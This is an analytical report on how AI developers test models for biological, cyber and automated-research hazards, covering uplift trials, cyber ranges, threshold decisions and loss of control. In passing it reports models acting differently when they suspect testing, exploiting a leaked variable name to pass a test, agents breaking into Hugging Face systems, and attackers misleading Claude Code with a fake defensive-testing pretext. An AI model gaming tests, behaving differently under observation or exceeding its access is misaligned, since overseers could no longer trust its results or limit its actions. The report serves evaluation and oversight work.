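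Anthropic has one model play the user in a conversation with the model being tested, which fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Suppose a model has an independent 2% chance of responding badly to each message. It would fail 2% of single-prompt tests but about 18% of ten-message conversations. The second figure could be higher if the user learns from each answer. Because the score depends on the length of the conversation, a developer should keep the length fixed when comparing models.

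The weakness of single-prompt tests was already known. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites earlier reviews which found that most safety evaluations judged individual responses. Such tests may have remained common because longer ones are harder to score automatically. According to Kumari, Anthropic cautions that an AI judge may pass a response that contains harmful information because it also includes a warning.

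### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks remain useful for following trends and comparing models, because everyone can run the same tasks under the same conditions. The trends and comparisons may be accurate even when the scores are misleading. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what testers want respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour, but models that scored better on them still tended to behave better in real use.

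A developer shouldn't assume that every test's results will carry over to real use. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies loss of control, on how hard it is to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. The developer can check by comparing how its models rank on the benchmark with how they rank in real use.

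Benchmarks can also give a cheap early warning. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate its full score on several benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97% to 99%. A developer could then test a model every day during training and investigate any sudden change. The full benchmark would still be worth running before release, since a shortened test is more likely to miss an unusual failure.

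Starting from observed problems is harder for the worst harms, because a developer can't wait for an epidemic to learn which questions it should have asked. The developer has to start with a risk model and look for near misses, such as a user who gets halfway through a dangerous laboratory procedure before a filter stops them.

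## Do tests of biological and cyber capabilities measure the danger?

Biological weapons are the clearest case of a harm that developers have to study before anyone has seen it. The usual worry is that a model could help a novice cause mass casualties. Anthropic calls this level CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, a model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. OpenAI's "High" level for biology similarly concerns a novice working with a known pathogen. Both companies have a higher level, CB-2 at Anthropic and "Critical" at OpenAI, for models that could help create new weapons, which currently takes rare experts.

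In a risk model for the novice, the person has to decide to try, obtain materials and a place to work, do the laboratory work, and then produce and release enough of the pathogen to cause an outbreak. OpenAI's tests for the High level concentrate on the laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge, the unwritten knowledge that people usually pick up at the bench or from a colleague.

### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

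OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four written tests of this step. OpenAI bases its thresholds on the answers of experts who took the same tests. For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score that only one in five experts beat. For the test of tacit knowledge, it is the score earned by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Written test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
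|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra is above the threshold on three tests if refusals count as correct, and on two if they don't. OpenAI counts them as correct because it wants an upper bound on what the model knows. On the tacit knowledge test, this counts as correct 16 questions that Astra declined to answer fully. Astra got about 86% of the other 44 right, so it would probably have passed the threshold anyway, unless the questions it refused were the hardest. SecureBio, which supplied the virology questions, leaves refused questions out of its scores. A pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score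 SecureBio had seen.

It is less clear how much a model with these scores would help a novice. The 36 virologists who took the first test averaged only 22.1%, yet they can presumably do their own experiments, so the test can't be measuring much of what makes them good at laboratory work. A model that scores 56% has a great deal of useful knowledge, but the novice still has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and do the laboratory work by hand. Nobody yet knows how much a rise in a model's score from 40% to 60% would improve a novice's chance of success.

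OpenAI partly accepts this. It concluded that Astra should "precautionarily" be treated as High, but said further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It also thinks two of the four tests may be close to their ceiling and is considering retiring them.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory step with people. From June to August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose.

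The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

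The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for the assembly task. Over the eight weeks, the people who had AI lost some of their confidence in it, while the people without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which makes sense if bench skills are easier to learn by watching.

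### What nine completions can show

The trial does not show that AI gives novices no advantage, because only nine people finished. If three more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 9.1%, which would have suggested that AI raised success by almost 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

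Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the combined results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is probably the most useful number from the trial, but it deserves less trust than a planned analysis because they chose the method after seeing how few people finished.

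The researchers' model estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the whole sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. A risk model that multiplied in 1.42 once for each of the three core tasks would give 2.9. That could be too high because the same few careful people may succeed at most of the tasks, in which case the three gains aren't independent.

The trial is good evidence against the most alarming claims about the models of mid-2025, such as that they made novices ten times as likely to succeed at an average task. But it can't settle the decisions that developers face. In the earlier cyber example, the developer could tolerate an uplift of up to 2 without safeguards. If a developer set the same limit for biology, the trial wouldn't show whether the models exceeded it, because the interval includes values both above and below 2.

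The trial also covers only part of the route to a weapon. The organisers supplied the materials and the laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would face a harder task, so completion rates would probably be lower in the real world. The uplift could be higher or lower than the trial measured, because the trial could not detect whether models help with finding suppliers and setting up a laboratory.

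### More recent trials

The models in the trial are now old. Participants had GPT-5, one of the newest they used, for only about the last two weeks, and OpenAI released Astra a year after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Four hours of training may not have been enough for novices to learn to use the models well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped.

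AI helped novices more in a trial of tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks that needed no laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices' involvement made the results worse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, takes the two studies as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That seems right, but the studies also used different tasks, so the gap between 1.4 and 4.2 can't be attributed solely to the difficulty of physical work.

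Developers' own trials have mostly been small planning exercises. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some had help from a Claude model without safeguards.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial of whether its model Beam helps novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than another model, Kimi K3, does. Graders checked the plans for 14 features a workable plan should have. Reflection says that, because of the small sample and one extreme result, it can conclude only that neither model gives novices material help. But the small sample is a reason to doubt that conclusion too, and a comparison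 between two models can't show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and those trials should be more informative.

### How developers judge CB-1 and CB-2

With so little evidence from laboratories, Anthropic's classifications depend heavily on judgement. *Section 2*, another set of notes on its documents, records that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely" crossed CB-1 in the spring of 2026. The model could give specific information that saved even experts time, but it reached the maximum score on many of Anthropic's tests. In July, Anthropic wrote that it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it later did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states more firmly that the model has CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical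 background synthesise a known weapon.

The evidence for that judgement came from automated tests and exercises with people, and it may well be good. But treating a model as CB-1 is different from judging that it is CB-1, and only the judgement requires evidence that a novice would get further with the model. The February trial couldn't provide that evidence, because it tested older models and found no significant effect on completion.

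Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model can functionally replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. The automated tests for this level include designing RNA sequences and predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly. But much of the evidence that Mythos 5.1 falls short comes from exercises in which the models failed to give people good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. Only a few people in the world can recognise such ideas, so other researchers would find these results hard to reproduce.

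The definition of CB-2 has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' policy documents, records that CB-2 used to cover helping moderately resourced teams that already had expert backing. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But a model that greatly helped such a team without replacing its best scientist would seem to fit the old wording better than the new. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, and still placed it below CB-2.

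For its own upper level, OpenAI relies on four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On the test with virus shells, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6, and its predecessor scored 0.529. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and set them partly by surveying experts, 14 for the three newest tests. It also says the tasks are less directly related to the threat than the design work they stand in for.

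OpenAI deserves credit for explaining why it retired an older test, which asked models to find the one working protein among five candidates. OpenAI didn't tell the models that only one worked, but some of them worked it out from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading transcripts and could not have found it from the scores alone.

### A practice network with nobody defending it

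In cybersecurity, the severe harm is large-scale damage to systems that people are actively protecting. OpenAI's examples are an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial equipment, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. An attacker usually has to find a way in, move from one machine to another, avoid detection, and reach something valuable before the defenders respond.

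The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models get through such a sequence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

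A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure didn't show how skilled it was with industrial equipment.

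Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely, since a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce three successes in ten. This imprecision matters less for judging danger, because an attacker who fails can usually try again, and AISI expected the models to do even better with more computing power.

The bigger problem is that the practice networks are easier than real ones. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the break-in. No security staff are watching, the network lacks common defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

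To see how much the alarms could matter, suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of triggering an alert that leads the defenders to shut the attack down. The attacker would then avoid every alert only about 19% of the time, and a 60% completion rate would fall to about 12%. The rate would fall only to about 43% if the chance of an alert were 1% per step, and to about 2% if it were 10%. Results from the practice network can't show which of these chances is closest to the truth.

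AISI rightly limits the conclusion it draws from its first results: Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended networks. It is now building networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI had to judge a model against tougher targets. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. Hardened systems are those whose makers have added protections against attack. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

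On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

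Some of the evidence was weaker than it looked. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different published flaw from its training, and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this version too, and used two zero-days in the process.

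The evidence closest to the threshold came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user account, Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

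This is much better evidence than a benchmark score because the targets were real, the flaws were new, and nobody had arranged for the attack to be possible. But it is OpenAI's own account, and the company withheld the products' names because their users may not yet be protected.

An outside test by Irregular, a company that specialises in testing AI models' offensive cyber skills, was a little less alarming. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious zero-days in a common database system, a browser and a mobile phone. But it solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. For the browser challenge, Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which normally confines an attack to one part of the browser.

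The two accounts can both be true, because OpenAI let Astra run for many hours with up to 64 copies working together, and the targets were different. But the accounts leave some doubt about whether Astra can break into "many" hardened critical systems, as the threshold requires, or only a few with a great deal of effort. OpenAI did not define "many". Treating the threshold as met seems reasonable, since Astra had broken into a browser and an operating system that billions of people might depend on.

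Neither company's tests included a security team that could respond. The closest substitute is Irregular's set of small tasks that measure evasion. Astra succeeded at these 52% of the time, compared with 51% for its predecessor, although it had improved to 100% at both finding flaws and attacking simulated networks. The evidence is limited, since there were only 22 small tasks across all three skills, but it suggests that an overall cyber score can rise quickly while the skill most relevant to a defended network barely changes.

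### What attackers have done so far

Records of real attacks include the defenders that the tests leave out. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's account, the model did most of the work, people made a handful of important decisions, and the group broke into a few of its targets. The attackers had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check.

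The model in that campaign was much weaker than Astra, so its low success rate is weak evidence of what attackers could do now. The case is more useful for checking the risk model. It shows that capable groups want to use AI agents in this way, and that they attack many organisations at once and continue with the ones they get into. A model that fails against nine out of ten defended networks could still help them do a lot of damage. People also continued to choose the targets, which no test of the model alone would measure.

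Models have also broken into real companies' systems with no malicious user involved, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. Because Hugging Face had real defences, the break-in is evidence about what models can do as well as how well developers control them.

None of these cases caused the multibillion-dollar damage that OpenAI's scenarios describe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos, and that they point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but a poor one for thinking both models are safe, because companies release such models with safeguards and attackers may need months to turn a new tool into a large operation.

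### The steps that remain unmeasured

| Step | Biological weapon | Attack on a defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to try | No test of a model can measure this | No test of a model can measure this |
| Gaining access | Written plans and computer tests, but no physical acquisition | Tests of finding flaws in real software; AISI's networks assume access |
| Doing the skilled work | One large laboratory trial, with models from 2025 | Many tests, some on real systems |
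| Overcoming the response | Outside the scope of these tests | A few small evasion tasks |

For biology, the most important gaps are probably physical skill and acquisition. Researchers know how to measure physical skill and mainly need to repeat the February trial with current models, more participants and easier tasks, so that more people finish. Acquisition is harder to test without creating the danger. SecureBio checks on a computer whether models can get around the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.728 on this test without its safeguards, barely above its predecessor's 0.726, and that reviewers doubted whether its best answer would work in practice. Suppliers could help find out whether such answers would work by running harmless test orders through their real checks.

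The largest gap in cyberattack tests is the defenders' response. Good evidence would come from testing the model on a network whose professional security team doesn't know when the attack will come. Testers could record how long the model stays undetected as well as whether it reaches its goal. This is expensive, but companies already pay human testers for similar exercises.

Even with better tests, a risk model for biological or cyber hazards would still need a range for the number of people who intend to cause harm, because the tests would not measure that number.

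### Is it sound to classify a model as dangerous to be safe?

When the evidence is this incomplete, it is usually sensible to treat a model as dangerous before anyone has proved that it is, because missing safeguards could contribute to an epidemic, while unnecessary ones inconvenience some researchers. But strict safeguards can also hinder cyber defenders. Defenders often need to demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited, which helps them decide what to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its normal safeguards, compared with 92% for users in OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Safeguards this strict need such a programme, or they will also weaken defence.

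A more serious weakness is that a model's classification can stay the same as the danger grows. CB-1 concerns helping novices with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns replacing experts in creating new ones. Once a model is at CB-1, its successors could become far more helpful to novices without crossing another threshold. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. Those safeguards may be adequate, but we can't tell from the classification.

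In the earlier cyber example, safeguards had to remove 75% of the added risk when the model multiplied attackers' success by 5. If a later model multiplied it by 20, they would have to remove about 95%. A developer that stops measuring uplift after classifying a model as dangerous would not know that its safeguards had become too weak.

A precautionary classification therefore works best when it is temporary. In cybersecurity, OpenAI took 25 days to replace "cannot rule out" with direct evidence from real software. Comparable evidence in biology takes longer to produce. Participants in the February trial finished in August 2025, and when the results appeared six months later, all three companies had newer models.

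## Can a developer tell when AI is speeding up its own research?

Evidence that is slow to gather goes out of date even sooner if models start to improve faster, and developers now use their own models to build the next ones. In June 2026, Anthropic discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people directing each step. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic thought this had not happened yet but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and that it could make it much harder for people to keep control of AI development.

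Faster research can cause harm indirectly, by leaving less time to deal with every other hazard. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build strong enough security for a model that could help with a biological weapon, and expects to have such a model in 18 months. If the pace of research doubles but the security work still takes 12 months, the model will arrive in nine months, three months before the security is ready.

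This can happen well before AI automates research completely. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility. METR agreed that the risk from the models of that time was very low, but based this partly on evidence Anthropic had not presented.

### Two companies, two thresholds

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to cross the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that Anthropic's models improve as much in one year as they would have in two. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues. The policy's wording is "observe or expect", so a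 forecast of such a doubling can be enough.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels. A model is High if, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, it helps as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI must then stop further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

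The gap between OpenAI's two levels is wide. A company whose research ran four times as fast as in 2024 would far exceed Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but fall short of OpenAI's higher level, a fivefold speed-up.

### Faster than what?

A developer can measure how fast its models improve, but it can't observe how fast they would have improved without AI, which it would need to know to work out how much of the speed comes from AI. Suppose a developer doubles its research staff, discovers a better training method and gives everyone a stronger coding model, all in one year. If progress then doubles, the benchmark scores will look the same whichever change was responsible.

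The developer could take AI away from a random half of its teams for a month. This would show how much AI helps a team with its ordinary work, but the teams without AI would still benefit from their colleagues' discoveries. A month is also too short to show how AI affects the quality of the next model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a serious attempt to estimate how much one company's AI research has sped up. The team worked on it for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of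 uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% figure affects how to read the threshold. METR's main calculation put the pace at 1.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.18 times the old rate without it. Progress would then be almost twice as fast as in the past, but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

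Anthropic's policy is unclear about which of these figures counts. It compares the pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which favours 1.6, and also with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without such help. But it requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests that the total pace counts.

### How a tenfold speed-up becomes 1.4

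AI can make one part of research much faster without making the whole much faster. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI speeds up only the coding:

| Part of the project | Without AI | Coding 10 times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3 weeks | 0.3 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Choosing ideas and interpreting results | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
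| Total | 10 weeks | 7.3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Speed-up of the project | 1 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

This is an example of Amdahl's Law. If a task takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. To finish this project in five weeks, the company would have to shorten the waiting or the thinking too. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports that Anthropic cited the law in June when it discussed what might slow progress.

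But researchers can change how they work. If writing code takes almost no effort, they can write more of it for each project, perhaps to test an idea on a small model before using scarce computing time on a large one. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, estimated the effect from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, whichever of several standard economic models he used.

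The eightfold rise is hard to explain if coding is one fixed step among several. In the example, even instant coding would let a researcher finish only 43% more projects, and so write 43% more code. Either Anthropic's researchers now use much more code per project, or many of the extra lines do little. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's note describes testing more product ideas in code than before but finding good ones about as often. Anthropic could check Kwa's assumption by giving engineers a random sample of old and new code, without dates, and asking how much of it they would miss if it were deleted.

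### Code, tasks, ratings and surveys

The share of code that models write is easy to measure but gives little evidence of how much they speed up research. If models write 80% of a company's code, people may be writing as much as before and the total may be five times larger, or the total may be unchanged and people may be writing a fifth as much. To tell whether research has sped up, the company would also need to know what people did with any time they saved.

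A developer can also give each new model the same slow program for training a small language model, and measure how much faster the program runs after the new model rewrites it. This makes models easy to compare. But if the rewritten program runs 50 times faster and an engineer could have written it in two days, the model has saved two days of work. The test measures how good the code is, and the developer still has to work out how much time the model saves.

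Fixed tasks also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 solved most of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. According to METR, the model also almost completed a long task of which earlier models had finished half to three quarters.

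Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers actual work. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work. A newer model might credit Claude more generously than an older one did, so a change of rater could explain part of the rise. Anthropic could check this by having the same model rate every month's work and asking the staff involved to rate a random sample independently.

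The 26% figure, even if accurate, doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But if Claude mainly led projects that nobody would otherwise have done, the speedup could be close to zero. The figure also excludes Claude's help on projects that people lead, which Anthropic told METR was the main way AI was speeding up its research.

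Developers can survey staff about speed, but people seem to find it hard to judge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a gain for one person is different from a gain for the company. An engineer could honestly report that coding had become 12 times faster even though the ten-week project above still took more than seven weeks.

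In its review of the February risk report, METR had already objected to the small sample and coarse answer options in Anthropic's survey. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What the capability trend shows

The trend in capability is closest to what Anthropic's threshold describes. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one score, using its own version of an index from Epoch AI, and checks how quickly the score rises from model to model. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from this index.

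The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on choices about the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The old rate may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. If a normal pace were 25% faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, and models may be improving more slowly at the messier parts of research.

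Outsiders could hardly have found this trend themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the released models are consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic first built Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models. METR could use those models' scores, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

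METR's conclusion still deserves some weight, partly because, according to thezvi, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

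METR examined only Anthropic. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance AI research by March 2028, but a target date doesn't show how much its current models speed up its work.

### From "not yet" to "met"

In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. On 1 September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1's effect on the pace of its research was "in line with current trends". This is reassuring only if the trend is steady, because a model can also be in line with a trend that is speeding up.

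Between those two assessments, Anthropic published its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it thought its estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

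METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The public wording therefore gave the more likely answer but omitted how close the judgement was.

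The next changes came in the documents for Anthropic's public share offering. As Zinner recounts, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

A week later, on 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it amended the prospectus again to say that it had now met the threshold. Both Zinner and thezvi quote the new passage. Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on the behaviour of its existing models.

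Both statements can be true, since one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can face lawsuits for leaving known risks out of a prospectus, which may be why Anthropic told investors first. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" when it filed the amendment, and on 30 November it announced a delay to training.

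### Should a forecast be enough?

Letting forecasts count makes sense for a hazard that moves this fast. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research on 1 January, and the developer finishes a new model every three months. If the developer needs four models to tell a new trend from one unusually good model, it won't know until the end of December. By then it will have made two years of progress at the old rate, with only one year of safety work. Anthropic has admitted that it missed an earlier acceleration, which suggests this problem is real.

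But if a company's forecast can put it over a threshold, the company can stay below the threshold by reporting a lower forecast. Outsiders cannot check what the company reports without seeing the forecasts themselves. Anthropic did not say in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its forecasts for future models were also among the evidence that METR could not publish.

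thezvi argues that Mythos 5.2 should already have counted. In the system card, Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When it refitted the trend 100 times to see how much the answer varied, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. He is right that these figures can't rule out a doubling. They don't show that one has happened, though, and they describe the total pace without separating out AI's contribution.

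The disagreement is about how sure Anthropic has to be. For biological weapons, it applied the safeguards for CB-1 to Opus 5 as a precaution. For Mythos 5.2's effect on research, it seems to have asked whether a doubling was more likely than not. A policy could settle this in advance, for instance by treating the threshold as met once the company estimates at least a 25% chance of a doubling within the next six months.

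Anthropic would then have to write down its probability. It could give METR the forecast behind that probability, including the index score it expects from each future model, and let METR publish how accurate the forecast was once those models were out. If Anthropic's forecasts were too low several times in a row, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the next forecast that put it below the threshold.

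## Do current tests show whether control could be lost?

A developer that hands more of its research to AI models must be able to direct, correct and stop them. Loss of control means that people can no longer do this reliably. A model can cause loss of control only if it is able to act against its overseers, is inclined to do so, and runs somewhere it has the chance.

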